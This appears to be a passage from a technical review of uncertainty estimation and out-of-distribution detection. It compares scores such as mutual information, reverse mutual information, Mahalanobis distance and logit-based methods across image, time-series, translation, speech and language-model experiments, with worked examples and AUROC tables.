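One reason is that the two quantities are hard to tell apart in practice. Their rank correlation across ImageNet images was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method that outputs or samples a second-order distribution. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they combined two different methods, the Mahalanobis score and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, the rank correlation was only 0.15.

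The test may also favour entropy, because blur and noise remove information from an image and can make it more ambiguous, while a sharp photograph of a new class need not be ambiguous. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on mutual information for corrupted inputs, but weaker evidence against relying on it for new classes. Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment did use new classes, and mutual information again did much worse than total uncertainty.

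### Unsure about the label, or outside the training data?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores of this kind cannot solve the problem, because a model can be unsure about the label of an in-distribution input and confident about the label of an OOD one.

A familiar input can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these photographs from photographs of new classes, they got an AUROC of only about 0.6.

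An OOD input can also get a confident label. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis method, which relies on those features, had an AUROC of 0.54. In another test, networks trained on ImageNet labelled pictures of striped textures as confidently as familiar photographs.

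They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the model also accepted more than 92% of pairs from each of two other datasets. One, SNLI, uses the same three labels, so accepting its pairs may do little harm.

Li and colleagues also argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. With unlimited training data, the posterior settles on one set of weights and the models' predictions no longer differ, but OOD inputs still exist. When the researchers trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed features, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

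This argument depends on the model, because unlimited familiar data would remove disagreement about OOD inputs only if it determined the model's behaviour everywhere. More familiar data would not reduce an RBF-kernel Gaussian process's variance far from that data, nor would it determine the unused weight in Young's linear example. The condition nearly holds for a small layer on fixed features, but familiar data may constrain a large network trained from scratch much less.

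Estimating the density of the inputs, as Aldomà and colleagues propose, does not fully answer the objection either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by how low their density is under the exact familiar curve gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives 0.92, because its density falls steadily towards the right, where the OOD inputs lie. If the OOD inputs lay on the left, the same model would give 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on where the OOD inputs are, which cannot be learned from the training data.

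Adding an "anything else" class helps a network reject unfamiliar inputs, but only those similar to the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected many bottles and cans but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

The best reply is that a detector can be useful in practice if its score is usually higher on OOD inputs, even when it measures something else. An AUROC of 0.96 on the far ImageNet collections shows that this is possible. Uncertainty about the label may even be more relevant to someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers. But there is no guarantee that a score will work on a new kind of input, and the striped textures show how completely it can fail on one.

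### When OOD inputs are rare

Benchmarks such as the one by Mucsányi and colleagues use equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, so they do not show how false alarms accumulate when OOD inputs are rare.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms are right. The same detector looks very different at other rates:

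| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. If the scores of normal and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99, higher than any in the OpenOOD table above. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would have to flag 43% of normal inputs to catch 95% of OOD ones. If one input in a thousand were OOD, only about one in 460 flagged inputs would be OOD.

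At that rate, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs would have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal input in a thousand for half its alarms to be right. Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on how much work or delay each alarm causes. A person can review a few flagged scans a day, but a robot that stops for every false alarm may hardly move.

### Time series with one label each

In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested OOD detectors on 13 datasets of sensor recordings, including gestures, sports movements and road traffic. Each recording contains many readings in order but counts as a single input. They trained each network on half the classes in a dataset and used the other half as OOD inputs. Because both halves come from the same source, a detector cannot succeed merely by responding to a different sensor or number of channels.

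Most of the detectors did poorly, including the highest class probability and several that do well on images. Detectors that model the network's features did best. One of them compresses the features to a few dimensions, reconstructs them, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Gungor and colleagues did not test ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout or evidential networks. Some of their training sets were very small, with as few as 120 recordings, so weak classifiers may explain part of the failure.

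Each recording in this benchmark gets one class label and one uncertainty score, even if it contains 1,751 readings. The network processes the whole recording and never takes its own output as input, so an early error cannot affect later estimates. The score also doesn't show at which reading something unusual began. In these respects, classifying a recording is like classifying a photograph, even though the readings are ordered in time.

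Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, tested models that forecast a number instead of a label. They used an artificial dataset and a real one containing seven years of weekly industrial gas deliveries in 29 areas. To create OOD inputs, they removed 98% or 100% of the training examples from one part of the data, such as the series with medium variability. They compared a model trained on this reduced set with one trained on the full set. A good epistemic score should rise for the part with missing data and stay about the same elsewhere.

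Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout passed in almost every set-up, while evidential regression failed in almost every one. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that poor settings could be the cause, although they had tuned them. The failure would also be expected given Meinert and colleagues' finding that the likelihood does not determine the epistemic part of the variance. All the methods had difficulty with the least variable series, even when the training data contained no examples from them. As in TS-OOD, the inputs were real measurements, here including recorded past demand, so the models did not have to use their own forecasts as inputs.

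## What changes when one estimate becomes a chain

The scores from the earlier sections still apply at any single step of a sequential task, because predicting the next word is ordinary classification. It is harder to get one score for the whole output, or an error bar for the hundredth step.

### Too many outputs to add up

Total uncertainty is an entropy, and computing it exactly requires one term for every possible output. A photo classifier may have ten possible outputs. A model that chooses from *K* tokens (words or pieces of words) at each of *L* steps has *K*^*L*. The translation models that Malinin and Gales tested have a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹² possible outputs for a sentence of 20 tokens.

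Malinin and Gales therefore estimate the entropy from a sample of outputs, in two ways. The joint-sequence estimate uses the probability *P(y)* of each sampled output *y*:

average over samples of −(1/L) ln P(y).

The chain-rule estimate follows each sampled output step by step and adds up the exact entropies of the next-token distributions:

average over samples of (1/L) Σ H(next token | tokens so far).

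For outputs of a fixed length, the joint-sequence and chain-rule estimates approach the same value as the number of samples grows, but they can differ a lot when there are few samples. Suppose a model writes ten tokens and at every step gives "a" a probability of 90% and "b" 10%. The true entropy is 0.325 nats per token. The joint-sequence estimate from a single output is 0.105 if the output contains no "b", 0.325 if it contains one and 0.545 if it contains two. About 35% of outputs contain no "b", so this estimate is often far too low. The chain-rule estimate is always 0.325 because it uses the whole distribution at each step, not just the sampled token.

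The chain-rule form can have a higher variance than plain sampling, although *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states that for KL divergence it never does. Suppose we want to estimate the entropy of a model whose only possible outputs are "aa", "ab" and "ba", each with probability 1/3. Every plain sample gives −ln(1/3) = 1.10 nats, which is the entropy of the whole output, so plain sampling has zero variance. The chain-rule sum varies, because it is 1.33 nats if the first token is "a" and 0.64 if it is "b". Plain sampling also has zero variance, and the chain-rule sum also varies, when we estimate the KL divergence from this model to one that makes all four two-token outputs equally likely.

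Such cases may be uncommon in practice. When Amini, Vieira and Cotterell compared a language model before and after fine-tuning on film reviews, the chain-rule estimates were the most stable of those they tried. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) estimates entropy the same way and reports that two to four sampled continuations were enough.

The joint-sequence estimate is still useful for judging one output, because it depends only on the tokens in that output. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a query from uncertainty about a response. A request to name a city in the UK has many correct answers, so its entropy is high even if the model has learned them all. Averaging over several outputs makes sense for OOD detection, which is about the input, but the other outputs may only add noise when the task is to find a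 bad translation.

Most translation models use beam search instead of random sampling, keeping only the few most probable partial outputs at each step. Each finished output appears once, however probable it is, so Malinin and Gales weight it in proportion to *P(y)*^(1/*T*), where *T* is a temperature. If two outputs have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, their weights are 80% and 20% at *T* = 1, and about 53% and 47% at *T* = 10. These two outputs account for only 5% of the total probability, so an entropy estimate based on them may be far from the entropy over all possible outputs.

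### Dividing by length

Both formulas divide by *L* because uncertainty adds up over a longer output. Ten tokens with a probability of 70% each have a total −ln *P* of 3.6, while fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each have a total of 5.3. The longer output has the higher total even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing by *L* gives 0.36 per token for the shorter output and 0.11 for the longer one.

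In Malinin and Gales's tests, dividing uncertainty by length usually helped. For chain-rule total uncertainty, it raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.83 on English sentences with shuffled words, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.27 on French sentences. They explain that the model mostly copies French text, and a longer sentence gives it more chances to fail to copy a token. The uncertainty jumps at that token, and averaging over the sentence hides the jump.

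Dividing by length can also replace one length bias with another. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how several scores change with length in translation, summarisation and school mathematics in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole output rose with length, as expected, but average uncertainty per token fell. This is probably because later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, though the measurements alone don't establish the cause.

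The length correction fits a straight line to uncertainty against length and keeps only each output's difference from that line. This is reasonable for translation, where the experiments showed almost no link between length and quality. In the mathematics problems, longer answers were more often wrong, so the method adds the link between length and quality back in, which requires examples with known quality.

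An answer's length can provide most of the signal in an uncertainty score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tried to tell a small language model's wrong answers from its right ones on a set of competition mathematics problems. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.55 when divided by length. Without the division it had 0.79, only slightly better than the 0.76 from counting tokens alone. For another score, a measure of confidence whose total grows with length, leaving out the division lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.24. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), dividing by length made only small differences, in no consistent direction.

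In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) warn that if the measure of correctness also depends on length, it favours uncertainty scores with a matching bias, and the AUROC then ranks the scores wrongly. Of the seven correctness measures they examined, those that use a language model as judge were the least affected. For OOD detection, an easy check is to report the AUROC of length alone, since OOD inputs may be longer or shorter than familiar ones.

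### One model for the whole chain, or a new mixture at each step

An ensemble has one way to average its models' predicted probabilities for a single label, but two ways for a chain. It can average the models' probabilities at each step and multiply the averages, which Malinin and Gales call a product of expectations. Or it can compute the probability of the whole output under each model and then average those probabilities, which they call an expectation of products.

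Take two models and two steps. At both steps, model A gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1:

| Output | Model A | Model B | Averaged per sequence | Averaged per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Both models assign "ab" a low probability, and so does the per-sequence average. The per-step average gives it 0.25, the probability that would result from choosing a model at random for the first token and choosing again for the second. Only the per-sequence average assumes that one model produced the whole chain. A Bayesian posterior over weights implies the same thing, because the right weights are unknown but stay fixed throughout the sequence.

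The per-sequence average also reweights the models based on the tokens generated so far. If the first token is "a", model A probably produced it, so A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the probability of a second "a" becomes 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Under per-step averaging, that probability stays at 0.5.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the weights are drawn afresh at every step. They call the alternative, drawing them once for the whole sequence, incompatible with generating one token at a time. But the update from 0.5 to 0.82 shows that the two are compatible if the decoder keeps a running weight for each model. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) also works per step. It runs every output through all the models in its ensemble, computes their disagreement at each token, and averages over only the most uncertain positions.

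Malinin and Gales got slightly better translations and transcriptions from per-step averaging, even though it isn't the theoretically consistent choice. They suggest that it suits beam search better because beam search also makes decisions one token at a time. Another possible reason is that no model in the ensemble is right throughout, so committing to whichever one fits the opening words discards the others' useful predictions about the rest.

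### The ceiling applies to the whole sequence

The choice of average matters more for mutual information, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models. In the two-model example, that limit is 0.69 nats. Under per-sequence averaging, the first token contributes 0.37 nats and the second 0.15. All later tokens together could add at most 0.18, however long the output became. Mutual information measures how much the output reveals about which model produced it, so later tokens add nothing once that is clear.

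For five models, the limit is 1.61 nats for the entire output, or an average of at most 0.016 nats per token over 100 tokens. If the ensemble is averaged again at each step, the limit applies to each step separately, so every token can contribute up to 1.61 nats. These figures follow from the definitions and were not measured in an experiment.

Suppose a detector uses five models with per-sequence averaging, and a familiar sentence of 10 tokens has a total mutual information of 0.4 nats, or 0.04 per token. No sentence of 100 tokens can reach that per-token value, even if it is in a language the models have never seen. Dividing by length therefore forces long outputs to score low, although it was supposed to make them comparable with short ones.

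Per-step averaging avoids this, but the result is no longer the mutual information of the sequence. In the two-step example, each step contributes 0.37 nats, for a total of 0.74, which is more than two fixed models can produce. The total is valid for an ensemble that chooses between A and B anew at each step and so contains four combinations.

Mutual information did much worse in Malinin and Gales's experiments when they computed it from the per-sequence average. On English with shuffled words, for example, the AUROC was 0.72 instead of 0.97. The ceiling may be part of the reason. The score could also be distorted because their formula gives all the models equal weight at every step, while the per-sequence average has already shifted its weight towards some of them.

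### Reverse mutual information

Malinin and Gales propose a different measure of disagreement. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from each model to the averaged prediction. Reverse mutual information swaps the two:

average over models of Σ p̄(y) ln [p̄(y) / p_m(y)].

Here *p̄* is the averaged prediction, *p*ₘ is the prediction of model *m*, and the sum runs over the possible outputs. The fraction inside the logarithm now has the single model at the bottom. If one model considers an output likely and another considers it almost impossible, *p̄* stays well above zero while *p*ₘ can be as small as we like. The measure therefore has no ceiling. For two models with opposite predictions about a single label, the values in nats are:

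| Model A | Model B | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.1/99.9 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 99.9999/0.0001 | 0.0001/99.9999 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

The difference is greater for a chain. If models A and B from the earlier example write 100 tokens, their mutual information under per-sequence averaging is at most 0.007 nats per token. Their reverse mutual information is 0.87 nats per token and hardly changes with length. (To check this, one can use Malinin and Gales's result that the two measures add up to the average KL divergence between pairs of models, which here grows by 0.88 nats with every token.)

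Reverse mutual information also takes less computation to estimate. The exact mutual information of a sequence requires separate samples from each model, so an ensemble of ten would have to generate ten sets of outputs. Reverse mutual information needs samples only from the averaged prediction, which the ensemble already produces when it translates. The estimate for each output is the average of ln [*p̄(y)* / *p*ₘ*(y)*] over the models, divided by the output's length. For the output "aa", the two logarithms are ln(0.41/0.81) = −0.68 and ln(0.41/0.01) = 3.71, which average to 1.52, or 0.76 per token. Running the ensemble already produces all these probabilities, but it still requires one pass per model at every step.

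One can also approximate mutual information without extra computation by averaging the step-level values along the ensemble's own outputs. But Malinin and Gales point out that this average does not approach the true sequence-level value, no matter how many outputs one samples.

Reverse mutual information also has drawbacks. It does not split total uncertainty neatly into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and it depends heavily on very small probabilities, as the last two rows of the table show. Lowering the probability a model gives an output from one in a thousand to one in a million barely changes its predictions but more than doubles the score. An unbounded score may rank novel inputs well, but its size is hard to interpret.

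### Errors that share a cause

For numerical outputs, adding up the variances of the steps gives an error bar for a whole trajectory if the errors are independent, but the error bar is too small if the errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a simulator predicts how far a robot moves at each of 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm per step. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The variances add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1 cm², so the standard deviation of the total distance is 1 cm. If every step is off by 0.1 cm in the same direction, the total is off by 10 cm.

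Cases in between are closer to the bad end than one might expect. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total over *n* steps is

n σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where σ is the standard deviation of one step. With ρ = 0.1, which would be easy to overlook in the data, the standard deviation is 3.3 cm, more than three times the independent value.

Epistemic errors are especially likely to be correlated across steps, because the same weights make every prediction. A simulator that underestimates friction will do so at each step. An ensemble can represent this if each member is run separately for the whole trajectory. Suppose one model predicts 1.1 cm of movement per step and another predicts 0.9 cm. After 100 steps they predict 110 cm and 90 cm, a standard deviation of 10 cm. Adding up the variance of 0.01 cm² from each step would instead give a standard deviation of 1 cm,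 because it treats the errors as independent, as if a new model were drawn at every step.

If the real errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, an interval of ±1 cm contains the true value about 8% of the time instead of 68%. The ranking might still hold, since harder trajectories may still get larger sums. Errors can also be negatively correlated, for instance when a controller corrects each overshoot, and then the sum of variances is too large. The calculation also assumes that errors simply add up, but in a real system an early error can grow or fade.

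Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, try to keep these correlations without an ensemble. They use the gradient of a prediction, which measures how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. If the weights are uncertain, a prediction with a large gradient is uncertain too. They assume that all weights are equally uncertain and independent, so the epistemic variance is proportional to the squared length of the gradient.

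For an output of *T* tokens they apply this to the average probability of the tokens. If *g*ₜ is the gradient at step *t*, the squared length of the average gradient is

(1/T²) [Σ ‖g_t‖² + Σ g_t · g_s],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different steps. The first sum is what one gets by treating the steps separately. The second contains the cross-step terms. If 100 gradients each have length 0.1 and point the same way, one change in the weights would shift all the predictions together, and the full expression is 100 times the first sum alone. That is the same ratio as between the variances for a shared bias and for independent errors. Computing all of this takes only one forward and one backward pass.

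The results depend heavily on the assumption that all weights are equally uncertain. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this assumption is safer than estimating the weights' covariance from substitute data, since the training data of large language models is usually unavailable. On a text classifier whose training data they had, scores based on equal uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.979 with scores based on all the data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 when they used data from a single topic. On small artificial problems with a single output, the rank correlation with slow but accurate Bayesian estimates ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

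The results for language models are mixed. A combination of the epistemic and aleatoric scores predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This was the best average among the methods compared. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the combination was close to guessing. These figures are for the complete score, so we can't tell from them how much the cross-step terms contribute. Gradients that point in opposite directions also cancel, so a response with two doubtful tokens can score near zero if the same weight change would raise one token's probability and lower the other's.

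### A chain that leaves familiar territory by itself

When a model continues from its own output, the risk that its later inputs will be unfamiliar depends on whether the chain can return to familiar ones. Suppose a familiar chain has a 1% chance of becoming unfamiliar at each step. If it can never return, 63% of chains are unfamiliar after 100 steps. If an unfamiliar chain has a 20% chance of returning at each step, the share levels off at about 5%.

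Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, study how total error depends on the horizon. They measure this error by the KL divergence between true sequences and the model's sequences, which equals the sum of the errors at each step, given the true earlier values. The part of the error due to limited training data grows in proportion to the horizon, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases, and they prove that no learning method can avoid this growth in general. Keeping the total error the same when the horizon doubles therefore takes roughly twice as many training sequences. They assume that the model never gives a token less than a fixed fraction of its true probability.

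A small total error also limits how much generated sequences can differ from true ones. By a standard inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two by at most the square root of half the divergence. With an error of 0.001 nats per step, the divergence after 100 steps is 0.1 and the limit is 0.22. If true sequences almost never enter some unfamiliar region, generated ones enter it at most about 22% of the time. After 1,000 steps the limit is 0.71, which is too weak to be reassuring. The limit is also based on an average over inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't apply when the first input is already OOD.

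*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes how one error makes the next more likely to cause failure. An output is acceptable while its distance from a reference output stays within a tolerance, and the distance accumulated so far is called drift. If the tolerance is 3 points and earlier errors have added 2, a token that adds 2 more makes the output unacceptable, although the same token would have been acceptable after a perfect start. The chance of failure at each step is therefore at least the chance after a correct start plus the chance of choosing a token that is unacceptable only because of the drift.

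If the first of these chances is at least ε at every step, the probability of an acceptable output of length *L* is at most e^(−εL). For ε = 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500, and drift lowers the probability further.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that errors add up, later tokens never repair earlier ones, and every step carries some minimum risk. These assumptions are more realistic for a program that must exactly match a specification than for a conversation, where a speaker can correct a mistake. Drifting from the reference is also different from being OOD. If a sentence has several good German translations, a perfect model will often depart from the reference and still write ordinary German.

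Majumdar also argues that errors do less damage where tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, as in code, than where each depends on the whole text, as in poetry. The formal result supports this only weakly. It sets an upper limit on how fast drift can lower reliability when dependence is local and shows that the loss is at least exponential when dependence is global, but both bounds allow the same exponential rate.

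A checker that finds and repairs an error resets the drift to zero. It could use an uncertainty score to decide where to look, but the score has to be computed along the way, because a score for the initial input cannot reflect later errors. Even step-level scores change in meaning as the chain grows. Malinin and Gales note that these scores depend mostly on the input at the beginning of a sequence and increasingly on the model's own earlier output towards the end.

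## Uncertainty in generated text and speech

Malinin and Gales tested these sequence-level scores on speech recognition and translation. Speech recognition models trained on English had far higher uncertainty on French speech, and nearly every score detected the French inputs. English-to-German translation models usually had lower uncertainty on French sentences than on English ones, so detectors based on total uncertainty did worse than guessing.

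### Six speech recognisers and ten translators

For speech, Malinin and Gales trained six networks from different random starts on LibriSpeech, a collection of English books read aloud. For translation, they trained ten networks on pairs of English and German sentences. Both ensembles performed better than single models. On clear recordings, the speech ensemble reduced the word error rate from 5.6% to 4.2%.

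The speech recognisers' OOD inputs were noisier LibriSpeech recordings, English conversation from meetings, and French speech. The translation models' familiar inputs were English news sentences, and their OOD inputs were LibriSpeech transcripts, news sentences with the words shuffled, and news sentences in French and German.

The table gives the AUROC. Mutual information is the average of the step-level values, and reverse mutual information is the joint-sequence estimate.

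| OOD input | Total uncertainty (chain rule) | Total uncertainty (joint sequence) | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: noisier recordings | 0.769 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
| Speech: meetings | 0.965 | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Speech: French | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Translation: audiobook transcripts | 0.660 | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| Translation: shuffled English | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
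| Translation: French | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |
| Translation: German | 0.408 | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 |

The choice of score hardly matters for speech, but for French text it determines whether the detector is useful or ranks most pairs of inputs in the wrong order. The values in the table use all the outputs that beam search kept. With only the best output, the joint-sequence estimate of total uncertainty did even worse on French, at 0.185.

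### Why copying looks like confidence

Once an English-to-German translation model starts copying a French sentence into its output, the next word is easy to predict, so total uncertainty is low at each step. An English sentence usually has several good German translations, so even a well-trained model spreads its probability over several words. Total uncertainty is therefore higher when the model translates correctly than when it copies the French.

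Averaging ten models doesn't solve this if most of them copy the input. Measures of disagreement between the models do better because they leave out the uncertainty that the models share. Reverse mutual information may do best because it rises sharply when even one model gives a copied word a very low probability.

Malinin and Gales tested a simpler measure of disagreement by having each model translate separately and comparing the wording of the results. On French input, its AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than chance, probably because models that copy the same sentence produce much the same text.

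Malinin and Gales give two reasons why out-of-distribution inputs are easier to detect in speech recognition than in translation. A recording contains information about the language, the speaker, the background noise and the microphone, while a translation model receives only a list of tokens. A recording also has one correct transcript, so the models have little aleatoric uncertainty about familiar speech, and a rise in total uncertainty is easy to notice. In addition, a speech recogniser can't copy its input, because the input is sound and the output is text.

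The number of correct outputs also affects how to weight the outputs in the beam. When Malinin and Gales gave the less probable outputs more weight, detection improved for translation, where several of those outputs may be good, but got worse for speech.

### Finding errors needs a different score

Malinin and Gales also used the uncertainty scores to find bad outputs. They replaced outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the average quality improved. On their scale, 0% means the score ranks outputs no better than a random order, and 100% means it ranks them perfectly by quality.

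The joint-sequence estimate of total uncertainty reached 66% on clear speech and 46% on German translation. Reverse mutual information was the best detector of French text but reached only 61% on clear speech and 29% on German translation.

The translation result may understate how well the scores work. Malinin and Gales measured quality by word overlap with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words counts as a bad one. Transcripts don't have this problem, and the researchers could also check individual tokens. On the meeting recordings, 41% of the tokens were wrong. Using the negative log probability of the chosen token to find these errors gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.75, compared with 0.41 for guessing.

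### Distance from the training data

An ensemble of ten translation models needs ten forward passes at every decoding step. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) looked for a detector that works with one model and adds almost no computation. Their main baseline was perplexity, which ranks outputs in the same order as the average negative log probability per token.

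A summariser trained on BBC news articles was tested on other kinds of text. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.424, so the model was usually more confident about these than about BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

Their own method ignores the output probabilities. It averages the network's internal features over all the tokens of an input or output, giving one vector *z*. It then measures how far *z* lies from the training examples with the Mahalanobis distance,

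MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors. This is the same idea as in the image detectors, but with one Gaussian for all the data because there are no classes.

Some texts are unusual in ways unrelated to the training domain. Ren and colleagues therefore subtract the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of web text. Suppose the only feature has mean 0 and variance 1 for news, and mean 4 and variance 4 for web text. An article with value 1 scores 1 − 9/4 = −1.25 and looks like news, while a text with value 4 scores 16 − 0 = 16 and looks OOD.

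They also trained a simple classifier to separate the two collections from the same features. The next table compares the AUROC of scores computed from the summaries:

| OOD text | Perplexity | Dropout, 10 passes | Relative distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.497 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
| News from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.774 | 0.962 | 0.982 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
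| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Casual chats | 0.851 | 0.956 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The feature-based scores clearly beat the probabilities, especially on news from other publishers. But the comparison doesn't fully test Bayesian methods, because Ren and colleagues used the dropout passes to average the perplexity and didn't measure disagreement between passes, the signal that detected French in the earlier translation experiments. They also gave their own scores an advantage by fitting them with web text, which may resemble some of the OOD texts.

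Out-of-distribution inputs were harder to detect in translation. Ren and colleagues trained an English-to-French model and tested it on medical texts, the Koran, software manuals, film subtitles and legal texts, among others. The relative distance of the input gave an AUROC of 0.84 for medical texts and 0.96 for the Koran, compared with 0.36 and 0.66 for perplexity. Every method failed on legal texts, where the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.39.

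That failure may be harmless. The legal texts came from a different source than the training data, but they shared a larger proportion of their words with it than any other test set did, and the model translated them better than its ordinary test sentences.

Perplexity is still useful for judging quality within the training domain. Its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.26 for BBC articles but only 0.07 for casual chats. Across all the rated summaries, the correlation was 0.30, and adding perplexity's percentile rank to that of the relative distance raised it to 0.42. A system can use the combined score to withhold the outputs most likely to be bad, which Ren and colleagues call selective generation.

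### Reading evidence from a language model's logits

More recent work applies evidential and Bayesian ideas to large language models, but mostly to detect wrong answers to familiar kinds of questions. For example, *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced LogTokU as a way to get an evidential score without extra training.

Ma and colleagues begin with questions that have several correct answers. When they prompted LLaMA 2 to name a US president, its most probable answer had a probability of only 0.377, although the model could generate many correct names.

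LogTokU tries to separate this case from real ignorance by treating the *K* largest logits as the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution. Its epistemic uncertainty is

K / Σ (α_k + 1).

Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 30 and 28. With K = 2, the first pair has an epistemic uncertainty of 2/40, or 0.05, and the second has 2/60, or 0.033, because the larger logits count as stronger evidence for the same prediction.

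Ma and colleagues score a whole answer by multiplying aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at each token, taking the inverse as the token's reliability, and averaging the reliability of the least reliable tokens. One doubtful name can therefore still lower the score of a long, easy sentence. On TruthfulQA, the score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, compared with 0.64 for entropy. It beat entropy by 2 to 8 percentage points on all six models tested. Because the score multiplies two quantities, these results don't show how much the evidence part contributes.

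A second test used only LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty. The model had to name the emotion in a tweet and could add a second label, which earned a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong. Using LogTokU to decide when to add the second label worked better than using entropy on all six models. Neither test compared familiar inputs with OOD ones.

It is harder to establish whether large logits reflect the amount of relevant training data. Ma and colleagues imagine a question that appears three times in training, with answers a, b and c, and another that appears 3,000 times with the same three answers. They argue that the second question should have larger logits, even though the probabilities are the same.

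As support, they rewrite the usual cross-entropy loss as an evidential loss plus a term that limits the size of the logits. But the rewritten loss equals the original, so adding 10 to every logit still doesn't change it. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits also sum to zero, so no training example directly pushes all the logits up together. Logits may still grow with experience because of how training proceeds, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

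### Perturbing the weights

TokUR, by Zhang and colleagues, instead estimates uncertainty from disagreement between noisy copies of a language model. It makes the copies by adding random noise to some of the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The original model writes the answer, and TokUR then uses the copies to estimate the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of every token. The method needs no training.

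The noise only loosely approximates a Bayesian posterior. It has the same strength in every direction the method perturbs, so it doesn't reflect which weights the training data left uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scores could find wrong answers to mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC on competition problems (MATH500) and school problems (GSM8K), with the best competing method for comparison:

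| Model and problems | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, competition | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.797 | 0.718 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, school | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, competition | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.764 |
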